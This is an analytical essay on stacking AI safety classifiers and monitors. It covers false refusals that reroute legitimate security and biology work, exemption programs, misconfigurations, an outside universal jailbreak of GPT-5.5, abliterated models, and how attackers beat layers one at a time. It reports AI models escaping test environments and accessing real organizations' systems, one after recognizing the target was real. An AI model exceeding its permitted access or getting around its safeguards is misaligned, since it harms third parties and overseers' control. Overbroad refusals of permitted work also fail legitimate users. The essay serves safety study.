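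Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally reacts to harmful requests and to professional research that could be used for good or harm, but it didn't publish miss rates from before and after the change. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so biologists couldn't use Fable for professional research.

Anthropic defends the broad classifier by saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. That is a fair reason to launch with too many refusals, since people with no interest in biology got a better model sooner, but it is a weaker reason to keep the rules that broad after release.

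### Requests that went to the wrong model

Some false refusals are hard for users to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for how it had restricted Fable's help with developing advanced language models and agreed to make those safeguards visible. OpenAI had a similar problem with programmers earlier that year.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the monitors may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and says the company expects the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users of the switch.

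On February 12, a paying customer wrote in *Ask HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, that the model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. One log doesn't show why OpenAI rerouted the requests. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) points to dozens of false-positive reports on the public page where users report problems with Codex. Those reports establish that the problem was real but not how common it was, since users who never noticed the switch wouldn't have reported it.

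Vaughan explains that after repeated flags, OpenAI could also reroute every request from an account until the user passed an identity check or the restriction expired. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to judge individual requests in most cases instead.

OpenAI still used account-level checks for GPT-5.6, however. If an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may run additional checks on everything the account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the topic. Once ChatGPT offers the model, a person's work in Codex can also slow down their ChatGPT conversations. Reporting a mistake through the feedback button doesn't immediately lift the checks. The burden on users is mostly delay, and they can choose to retry with a faster but less capable model.

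The formula for false refusals treats each request separately, so it understates how much an account-level safeguard can harm one user. After a few wrong flags, the safeguard can slow or weaken responses to that user's next several hundred requests, including ones that no classifier would have flagged.

### What the published figures measure

Developers publish few false-refusal figures, and the ones they publish have different denominators. Anthropic reports that its probe-and-classifier cascade would have refused 0.05% of production traffic. Harmful requests are so rare that it is reasonable to count all of these refusals as false. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 false refusals daily.

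Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that over 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). The resulting rate of up to 5% of sessions isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% rate per request, because one session can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions will have at least one. The gap per request would then be about fivefold rather than a hundredfold. The Fable figure also covers more kinds of request, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's capabilities into another model.

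The figures also depend on which requests the developer considers legitimate. In its guide to Fable's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block everything prohibited, such as writing ransomware, and also "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and exploit development. They still block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use". Anthropic says a block is likely to be a false positive only when the work is benign, such as debugging or analyzing logs. The classifier is therefore working as intended when it blocks a tester who has a client's permission to attack the client's server. This is a false refusal in the ordinary sense, but it may not appear in a developer's false-positive rate.

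In November 2026, Anthropic warned against relying on refusal rates. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing and reporting safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model could score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

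The same applies to a stack, since a stack that refuses everything has no joint misses. Fallback routing makes the effect on legitimate users harder to measure, because rerouted requests get answers and so a count of refusals leaves them out. The developer also has to check whether the weaker model's answers were good enough for the task.

Anthropic also asks developers to report statistical uncertainty, which matters a great deal at such low rates. If a stack refuses 20 of 10,000 legitimate test requests, the measured rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.12% to 0.31%. That test is too small to show whether a new layer had raised false refusals by a quarter. At 10 million legitimate requests a day, such an increase would mean 5,000 more refusals daily.

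### Exemptions are another layer

The usual remedy is to exempt users the developer trusts. OpenAI announced its program for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the same day in February that it introduced the new safeguards for all users. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a similar program for life scientists.

An exemption program can turn away a legitimate professional, who then keeps getting refusals, or admit someone who shouldn't have access, who then faces looser safeguards. The security workers discussed earlier have 67% of their requests refused. If a program admitted the people who send 60% of those requests, and their refusal rate fell to 10%, the group's overall rate would still be about 33%. About half of the refusals would remain, and more than four fifths of those would fall on people outside the program, who might be students, volunteers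 who maintain free software, or programmers whose code happens to resemble an attack. OpenAI recognized that joining "may not be a good fit for everyone", so it planned to check requests instead of accounts.

Trusted Access adds rules of its own. Individuals must verify their identity, companies must apply separately, and researchers who need still more capable models must be invited. Approval isn't automatic, and other safeguards still apply. In company-managed workspaces, the exemption covers only approved internal users and tasks, so a security firm can't extend it to its clients.

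The exemption can also require work from the customer. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tells customers to set up their project and a list of permitted network addresses before sending any requests. If the customer's software can take sensitive actions, OpenAI advises checking each proposed action against the approved scope, pausing unclear ones until a person approves them, and refusing by default when no reviewer is available. These are sensible precautions, but they give the exempt customer another set of safeguards to configure, and any false refusals they cause won't show up in OpenAI's figures.

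## Does a larger stack get misconfigured more often?

A larger stack has more settings, so there are more chances to get one wrong. Firewall audits and studies of data breaches support this. How much a wrong setting matters depends mostly on how many layers it disables.

### How the settings multiply

By Ferguson and Schneier's counting method, a stack of seven layers has 21 pairs of layers that might interact and 128 combinations of layers switched on or off. An eighth layer raises these numbers to 28 and 256. The actual numbers are larger, because a developer also sets thresholds, serves different customer tiers and runs more than one model version. If each of the seven layers can be off, lenient or strict, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With three customer tiers and two model versions, there are 13,122, and an eighth layer would triple that.

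Most of these combinations will never occur, but a developer may deliberately run several at once. OpenAI varies its enforcement thresholds for cybersecurity by product, gives approved testers a more lenient monitor, and can move a suspicious account to stricter blocking. Only two products, two levels of access and two levels of blocking would produce eight different stacks.

A red-teaming result applies to the stack that the red team attacked. An attack that fails at one threshold may succeed at a slightly looser one, and another product may run the same prompt through different layers. A developer who tests only the strictest configuration learns little about the other seven configurations.

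If no layer changes what another reads, Yang's method covers all 128 combinations by running each layer once, which is less work than testing each combination separately. This doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts to the particular configuration.

A developer can still test a sample of configurations. For seven layers, eight well-chosen configurations are enough to test every pair with both on, both off, and each on without the other. This should reveal most problems that two layers cause together, but it could miss a problem that needs three.

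### When a wrong setting matters

A larger stack gets misconfigured more often. Suppose mistakes independently switch off each layer for 2% of traffic. In a stack of seven, at least one layer is then off for about 13% of traffic (1 − 0.98⁷), compared with 2% for a single layer.

A larger stack can still be much safer. A layer that misses 10% of harmful requests when it is on misses 11.8% once we include the time it is off. Two such layers that fail independently together miss about 1.4%, which is more than the 1% the developer planned for but far less than the 11.8% one layer misses.

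Misconfiguration does much more harm if one setting controls every layer. Five independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss only 0.001%. But if a single wrong setting switches off all five for 1% of traffic, the joint miss rate rises to about 1%, a thousand times higher. A sixth layer behind the same setting would make almost no difference. So the number of settings matters less than whether any one of them can disable several layers.

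### Firewalls

A firewall decides which traffic may pass between networks by following rules that administrators write. Companies keep these rule sets secret, so public data on them is rare. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, could examine 37 rule sets because he had led the development of a commercial firewall-auditing tool. He looked for 12 errors that violated well-established guidelines, such as letting any kind of traffic in from outside. Nine of the errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error.

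Wool measured complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of network objects (the named sets of addresses that rules refer to) and the number of pairs of network interfaces (the firewall's connections to different networks). The average score was 1,121. Every firewall with three or fewer errors scored under 100, but two others that scored under 100 had six or more errors, so a simple rule set could still be badly configured.

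Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the analysis with more data, a second manufacturer and a longer list of errors. He also changed the complexity score, so the two columns below don't use quite the same scale. The last two rows come from the formulas he fitted to each data set.

| | 2004 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 from Check Point | 54 from Check Point, 30 from Cisco |
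| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Kinds of error counted | 12 | 36 |
| Expected errors at a complexity of 100 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Expected errors at a complexity of 1,000 | 8.4 | 14 |

In both studies, more complex rule sets had more errors, but the number rose slowly, by about 2 errors in the first study and 8 in the second for each tenfold increase in complexity. Ferguson and Schneier expected weaknesses to grow much faster than the number of options. Wool's data can't test that claim because he counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it, so the total could never exceed 12 in the first study or 36 in the second.

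The 2004 study is also weak evidence about interactions. The average firewall had about four interfaces, or six pairs, so the pairs contributed about 6 points to a typical complexity score of over 1,000. Wool mainly showed that longer rule sets contain more kinds of mistake. He later decided that the first score gave too little weight to interfaces, and for the Check Point firewalls in the 2010 study he multiplied the number of rules by the number of interfaces.

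Complexity may not have caused the errors. In the 2004 study, firewalls running on Sun's operating system tended to have the most errors, although they were the most expensive. Wool suggested that they had longer histories, more administrators and greater complexity. Any of these could be the cause, and complex firewalls usually also have long histories and many administrators. The companies were also willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, so their firewalls may have been worse than most. Wool cofounded a company that sells such software.

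Default settings made a difference too. Check Point changed several defaults in version 4.1 of its software, and firewalls on that version or later had an average of 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 on earlier versions. Wool had hoped for a drop of up to five errors. He thought the improvement was smaller most likely because customers kept their old, insecure settings when they upgraded. In the 2010 study, newer software made no significant difference, because all 36 errors came from rules that administrators had written themselves. If an AI developer releases a better default threshold, it may likewise not reach customers who carried over an old configuration.

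Nearly all the firewall errors Wool found were rules that let too much through, and one such rule can be enough to let an attacker in. A classifier that can only refuse doesn't open a path in this way. The parts of an AI stack most like firewall rules are its exemptions, such as trusted-access programs, looser thresholds for certain customers and special modes for testing. Wool's findings are therefore a better argument against accumulating exemptions than against adding a second classifier.

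### Adding a part to reduce complexity

Wool advised giving each new network its own small firewall instead of connecting it to the main one. This adds a device but keeps its rules separate from the rest.

By his own formula, following this advice can raise the expected total number of errors. A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 should have about 14 of the 36 errors. If another network raises its complexity to 1,200, the expected number rises only to 14.6. A separate firewall with a complexity of 100 should have 6 errors, which brings the total to 20. The case for separate firewalls therefore has to be that each error exposes less, since those 6 errors affect only the new network.

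Tanriverdi and colleagues drew a similar distinction in a 2025 study of 445 hospital systems, using data from 2009 to 2017. Some organizations have many links between their parts, but those links follow a structure that people can describe and check. Others depend on ad hoc interactions, which are much harder to predict. They found that a platform shared across the hospital system reduced data breaches, even though it added technology.

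A shared platform could help because it needs fewer connections. Ten hospitals that exchange records directly may need up to 45 connections, while ten that share a platform need only ten. A developer can similarly send every safeguard's verdict to one component that makes the final decision, instead of letting safeguards adjust each other. But a single setting in that component could then disable every safeguard. Hospital systems that invest in a platform may also invest more in security generally, which could explain some of the reduction.

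Liang, Srinivas and Xue (2025), in *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches*, studied a much larger group, 5,072 US public companies from 2004 to 2021. Companies that made more acquisitions had more breaches, and the increase was larger when the two companies were in different businesses or differed greatly in size. We would expect this if the danger comes from joining systems that nobody designed to work together.

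Two other results from Liang and colleagues complicate that explanation. Acquisitions with more publicity led to more breaches, which suggests that some of the effect comes from attracting attackers. And buying a more vulnerable company led to fewer breaches than buying a less vulnerable one. One guess is that buyers take more care when they know a system is weak. A merger also changes a company's staff and size, so the study is only indirect evidence about adding a safeguard.

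### The GPT-5.5 test that nobody could repeat

In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to get past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI reports that the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak got prohibited answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

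OpenAI then made several updates to the stack. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI doesn't describe the issue in its system card, so we can't tell whether a smaller stack would have avoided it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the model was already publicly available in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API.

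OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers, and it says the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak from their campaigns. But OpenAI had already seen those attacks, and a developer who patches a stack against a list of attacks should expect it to block that list. The institute's original test measured how long skilled people need to find a new attack, and there is no published measurement of this for the stack OpenAI launched.

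This case is one incident with an unknown cause, so it is weak evidence that larger stacks get misconfigured more often. It does show that a configuration error can reduce assurance even if it lets no harmful request through. The final stack may have been excellent, but the outside body that had just broken the previous one couldn't confirm that. Yang's judges had a related problem when the service answered with a model version Yang hadn't requested, so in both cases the testers did not get the version they meant to test.

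### One flag that switched off two safeguards

The clearest example of a single setting disabling several layers comes from Anthropic. On its human feedback platforms, people, many of them contractors hired through outside vendors, converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any of this traffic. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

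The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Blocking and review therefore depended on the same flag, though a diagram would show them as two layers, with people able to notice what the classifier failed to stop. The loss of logging also helps explain why the gap lasted so long, since the review queue would have been empty whether or not anyone was misusing the model.

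A third safeguard, contractor vetting, was weak in the same place. The vendors did the vetting, not Anthropic, and many of them couldn't screen out even the less sophisticated threats that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but it depends on how well one model recognized harmful conversations in a very large amount of text.

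The damage to assurance was greater. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't consider the feedback platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk from its models at that time as "low" instead of "very low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps like this exist. Even if every test of the classifiers had been accurate, the February conclusion would still have been too confident, because the tests covered a configuration that 50,000 people weren't using.

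This failure came from an exemption that applied where it shouldn't have, much like the overly broad rules in the firewalls Wool studied. The number of classifiers had little to do with it.

### Test environments with one barrier

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found a simpler kind of failure.

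Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, although one kept going after recognizing that its target was real. The earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed until July. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't detected anything either.

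Anthropic normally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, which is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It says the usual safeguards would have blocked the behavior. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. Having fewer layers did not prevent the configuration error, and it meant that one error was enough to cause harm. Of the incidents here, this one is the strongest evidence for defense in depth.

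Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests without internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It asked them to monitor each run as it happens and to check that the task is solvable, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another.

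As one of the practices, Anthropic now wants testers to write prompts that tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the old wording becomes false and encourages the model to treat real systems as simulated ones. The new wording still applies, so this small safeguard doesn't depend on the setting that failed.

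Anthropic had also found many configuration problems in its training environments. In April, before it knew about the incidents, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic attributed some of its trouble to messy code that had accumulated over time, and it now requires every environment to follow an agreed specification and pass a new review. This resembles the hospitals' shared platform more than simplification, because Anthropic added rules and checks to make the environments more uniform.

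Anthropic also says that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect behavior this serious. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured test that cannot be solved within the permitted boundaries, to see what a model does when its environment is wrong. A developer could check a safeguard stack similarly, by sending known harmful requests through every route into the model and confirming that something blocks and records them. On the feedback platforms, this check would probably have exposed the flag within weeks.

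## How do people behave when more layers are added?

Even a correctly configured safeguard can change how the people around it work. The best-known argument that such changes can cancel a safeguard's benefit comes from Sagan (2004), *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which discusses guards at nuclear facilities. US authorities rushed to deploy more guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that doing so could reduce security. An added guard might be working for the attackers, each guard might rely on the others, and managers who felt well protected might take more risks.

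### An added part that can defeat the others

Sagan's simplest example of a common-mode error, a fault that makes every component fail, is a jet engine that explodes or catches fire and destroys the others. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he writes that an extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also fail in this way. For illustration, he assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines.

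Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights, and that a plane can fly on one engine. With a single engine, the plane crashes on 1% of flights. A second engine almost eliminates crashes from simple loss of power, but it doubles the chance of a destructive failure from 0.4% to 0.8%, so the total is about 0.8%. A third engine has almost no loss of power left to prevent and adds another 0.4%, which brings the total to about 1.2%, worse than with one engine. For *n* engines that each fail with probability *p*, if a share *c* of failures destroys the rest:

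chance of a crash = 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis to conclude that two engines on the 777 would be safer than three or more. The 40% is his assumption, though, and a much lower share would favor more engines if *p* were high enough. The beta factor describes causes of failure that the layers share, which can make an extra layer useless. This calculation instead covers the risk that each added engine could itself destroy the whole plane.

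A guard can do the same, because guards carry weapons and know the defenses. Sagan gave an example in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a Stanford panel discussion. In 1984, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats after a crackdown on a Sikh uprising, and her security service added guards. One of them conspired with a bodyguard she already trusted, and the two shot her when they were alone with her. Because one of the killers was already on her staff, the case shows the danger of insiders more clearly than the danger of adding guards.

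Sagan built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that we should expect accidents in them. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's extensive redundancy made its workings unpredictable even to its designers. Sagan added an account of how people respond to redundancy.

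The same issue of *Risk Analysis* carried several replies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but argued that a larger force can also handle an insider better. One guard changing sides puts the defenders in serious trouble when five guards face three attackers, but makes little difference when there are twenty guards. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone.

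Among AI safeguards, this argument applies to those that have power over other layers. A classifier that can only refuse is unlike Sagan's engine, because its failure leaves the other classifiers running. An employee who can switch off the classifiers or grant exemptions is more like an armed guard, so a new human review team could add risk if its members get that power. This is only an analogy, since the best-documented failure of this type, on Anthropic's feedback platforms, came from a setting, not a disloyal reviewer.

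### Relying on the next person

Sagan calls the second danger social shirking. Engineers can usually ignore it because a spare pump works the same whether or not there is another. But guards know about each other, and each may leave the work to someone else.

According to Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe*, which summarizes Sagan's article, a lone witness to a crime calls the police 75% of the time, and each additional witness makes any one person 15% less likely to call. Sagan applies the 15% to guards, but Bunn treats that as an assumption because no public data show how strong the effect is among guards.

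The form of the assumption matters a great deal. Sagan subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn tried multiplying by 0.85 or 0.95 instead, and he also tried a case in which guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered become more effective as their force grows. The table works out the chance that at least one guard is effective:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
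|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In Sagan's version, six guards provide no protection, which Bunn thought implausible because many facilities employ far more. With the milder assumptions, more guards help a lot at first and then add little or slowly do harm. Bunn concluded that theory alone can't show where a real guard force is on the curve, and he proposed collecting data from exercises with mock attackers. He warned that guards know when an exercise is under way, so the exercises may not reveal shirking.

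*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economics paper, shows that even people who aren't lazy make less effort as their team grows. Each person weighs the effort of checking against the chance that everyone else will fail, and a larger team makes that chance smaller. Whether the larger team is still more reliable depends on how quickly the benefit of relaxing further shrinks.

The usual examples are hard to interpret. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Donald Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the mistake.

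Apostolakis (2004) objected in *Redundancy and nuclear security* that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) summarizes the objection in *How a System Backfires*, explaining that one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so another guard isn't a spare in the engineering sense. Human reviewers who see only what a classifier flags aren't spares for the classifier either, because they never see what it misses.

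Shirking could affect AI safeguards when people share the work. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, Anthropic, the cloud platform and the customer could each assume that another will notice a problem, but no one has published measurements of whether they do. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access was a failure of divided responsibility, but it doesn't show that either company made less effort because it trusted the other.

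*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it to a particular use. Both choose how much to invest in safety and performance, and they bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. In the model, suitable safety standards for both companies lead to more safety and better performance than either no regulation or standards for only one company. The standards commit each company to its share of the work, and similar commitments might help a developer and a customer who divide a review queue. The model doesn't include a cloud platform or a human reviewer.

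### Taking more risk behind better protection

The third danger is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because protection has been added. Sagan cites research finding that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles increased child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was meant to hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer worried about the cold. Four senior managers had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

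The presidential commission on the accident emphasized pressure to launch in explaining the decision, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasized rules that had made unusual risks seem acceptable. Sagan's explanation fits the managers' testimony about the second seal, but the three explanations are compatible, and one case can't show how much each mattered. The accident also depended on a common-mode failure, because the cold affected both seals. The managers would have been right to rely on the second seal if the cold had affected only the first.

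*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), another reply to Sagan, distinguishes how designers intend a system to work from how it works in daily operation. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was making people feel safe.

People don't always respond to safety measures by taking more risk. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a 2000 review by Hedlund, which found that the response depends on whether people notice the measure, think it affects them, have a reason to change their behavior, and control the situation. A company deciding whether to release an AI model probably meets all four conditions, because it built and tested the safeguard, earns money from the release and chooses the date. An ordinary user may not meet even the first, since they may not know the safeguard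 exists.

### A simulation of the three dangers

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of Sagan's argument and found support for two of the three mechanisms. The equations are in an earlier conference version. The model starts with eight guards at two facilities that need ten, for a security score of 0.8 against a target of 1. Administrators learn about a shortfall after a delay and hire in proportion to it, so if they perceive a 10% gap, they seek 10% more guards. With no other effects in the model, the score rises to the target.

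He then added infiltration. The administrators can properly supervise only ten guards, and the chance of infiltration rises steeply beyond that, so that it is 20 times as high with twelve guards as with ten. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, so the administrators hire more guards, which leads to more infiltration. Security improves at first but falls before reaching the target, and the administrators keep hiring until they reach the limit of their budget.

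Shirking alone didn't reduce security, but it made security more expensive. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls as the force grows but never drops below 55%. Under that assumption, reaching the target takes about 17 guards instead of 10. When combined with infiltration, shirking made security worse because there were more guards than the administrators could supervise.

Overcompensation alone didn't cause a decline either. Administrators opened new facilities when security looked good, but they also hired guards and used the facilities less when security looked bad. Over a longer period, they kept expanding until infiltration could do serious damage, no matter how weak the attackers had been at the start.

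These results depend on the assumptions, because Ghaffarzadegan had no data on real guards. For example, shirking alone could cause a collapse under Sagan's assumption that six guards become useless. The simulation is more useful for comparing policies. When Ghaffarzadegan let the capacity to supervise guards grow with their number, security rose toward the target instead of falling. An AI developer might also need more people to check exemptions, settings and reviewers each time it adds a layer that relies on them, although nobody has tested this.

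### Releasing more capability because the safeguards are better

Anthropic defended Fable 5's strict classifiers as the alternative to holding the model back, using safeguards as a reason to release a more capable model.

The purpose of a safeguard may be to let people do more at the same level of risk. A railway that installs better brakes can run its trains faster without making them more dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that people may adjust how they use AI "to reflect the degree of safety achieved", with more caution when failures would be worse. On this view, a developer that improves its safeguards but never releases more capability wastes part of their value.

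The trade goes wrong when the developer overestimates the protection. Suppose 100 harmful requests a day reach a model whose single safeguard misses 10% of them, so 10 succeed. The developer adds a second layer that also misses 10% and, assuming the layers fail independently, expects only one request to succeed. It then releases a model that does ten times as much harm per successful request, expecting total harm to stay the same. If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.43, about 4.9 requests succeed, and total harm is nearly five times what it was before. Measuring how often both layers miss the same request would have shown the developer that the new model could be only about twice as harmful per successful request without raising total harm.

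The trade can also be unfair even if the developer's estimate is right. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt bears part of the extra risk, but the victims of a cyberattack may get nothing from a better model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the seat-belt comparison to argue that safety features in AI can lead to riskier use. The comparison is an analogy and doesn't measure what AI companies or their customers do.

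*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, makes a more radical argument. It compares safety measures to chalk that lets a climber who would have fallen from four feet climb much higher and then fall to her death. If a safety measure only postpones an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful, and failures get worse with power, the paper argues that we should not provide the measure.

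The conclusion follows, but it rests on very strong assumptions that a serious failure is coming and that the safety measure can't prevent it. The argument fails if the measure gives people time to fix the problem, or if they can stop climbing when they see a warning. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its release, so at least some decisions to release more capability are reversible.

### Working around a safeguard

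Norman agrees with Sagan and adds a fourth danger, which he calls the dedicated worker problem. When security gets in the way, the people who care most about finishing their work bypass it. They prop open locked doors with wastebaskets and write down passwords that are too complicated to remember. Norman doubts that training solves this, because well-trained and highly motivated people do it too.

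In the best-documented AI example, the users were defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use advanced models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on models including Claude Opus and Fable mistook its reverse engineering for an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Switching was probably good for security, since it let a victim investigate an attack, but it also shows that a determined user can avoid a system's safeguards altogether.

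InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints from security professionals that even verified users may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat thinks such policies push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open models such as GLM. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense says his colleagues search for vulnerabilities and develop exploits on local models, but they do this to keep valuable findings inside the company. People who move to local models may be avoiding refusals, protecting secrets or saving money, and these accounts don't show how many left because of refusals.

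Removing a model's refusals has also become easier. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration changes a model's internal numbers so that it no longer refuses, and one free tool can do this within minutes. Such models are easy to find, but the count is not evidence that stricter safeguards on commercial models caused the growth.

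*Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that two security companies found hundreds of publicly reachable installations where someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance, says responsibility for an open model is shared after its release, but the original developer should still anticipate foreseeable harm. The developer can't monitor accounts or review conversations on someone else's computer, so a model running there lacks the later layers of a commercial stack.

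A developer's joint miss rate counts only requests that reach the stack, so it leaves out people who move to other models. Suppose a new layer stops 50 harmful requests a day, but 20 of the people behind them get equally useful help from an unguarded open model. The developer would count 50 prevented successes, while the true reduction is 30. The difference is smaller when the open model is less capable than the guarded one, as it often is, but it grows as open models catch up. When legitimate users leave, the developer's false refusal rate can also fall, simply because the people it refused most often have stopped asking.

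## Must an attacker defeat every layer at once?

The joint miss rate describes requests that go through the stack once. A determined attacker who is refused changes the request and tries again, and may learn something from each failure. How much a stack slows them down depends on whether they must beat all the layers in one attempt or can work on them one at a time.

Suppose three independent layers each let 1 in 100 attempts through. If the attacker can't tell which layer blocked an attempt, they need a single attempt that gets past all three, which takes about a million tries on average (100 × 100 × 100). But if they can tell, and can keep whatever worked against one layer while working on the next, each layer takes about 100 tries and all three take about 300.

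| Layers | Average tries if the attacker must beat them all at once | Average tries if the attacker can beat them one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

People who cite the product rule are thinking of the middle column, where a new layer multiplies the attacker's work by 100. In the last column, it adds only 100 tries.

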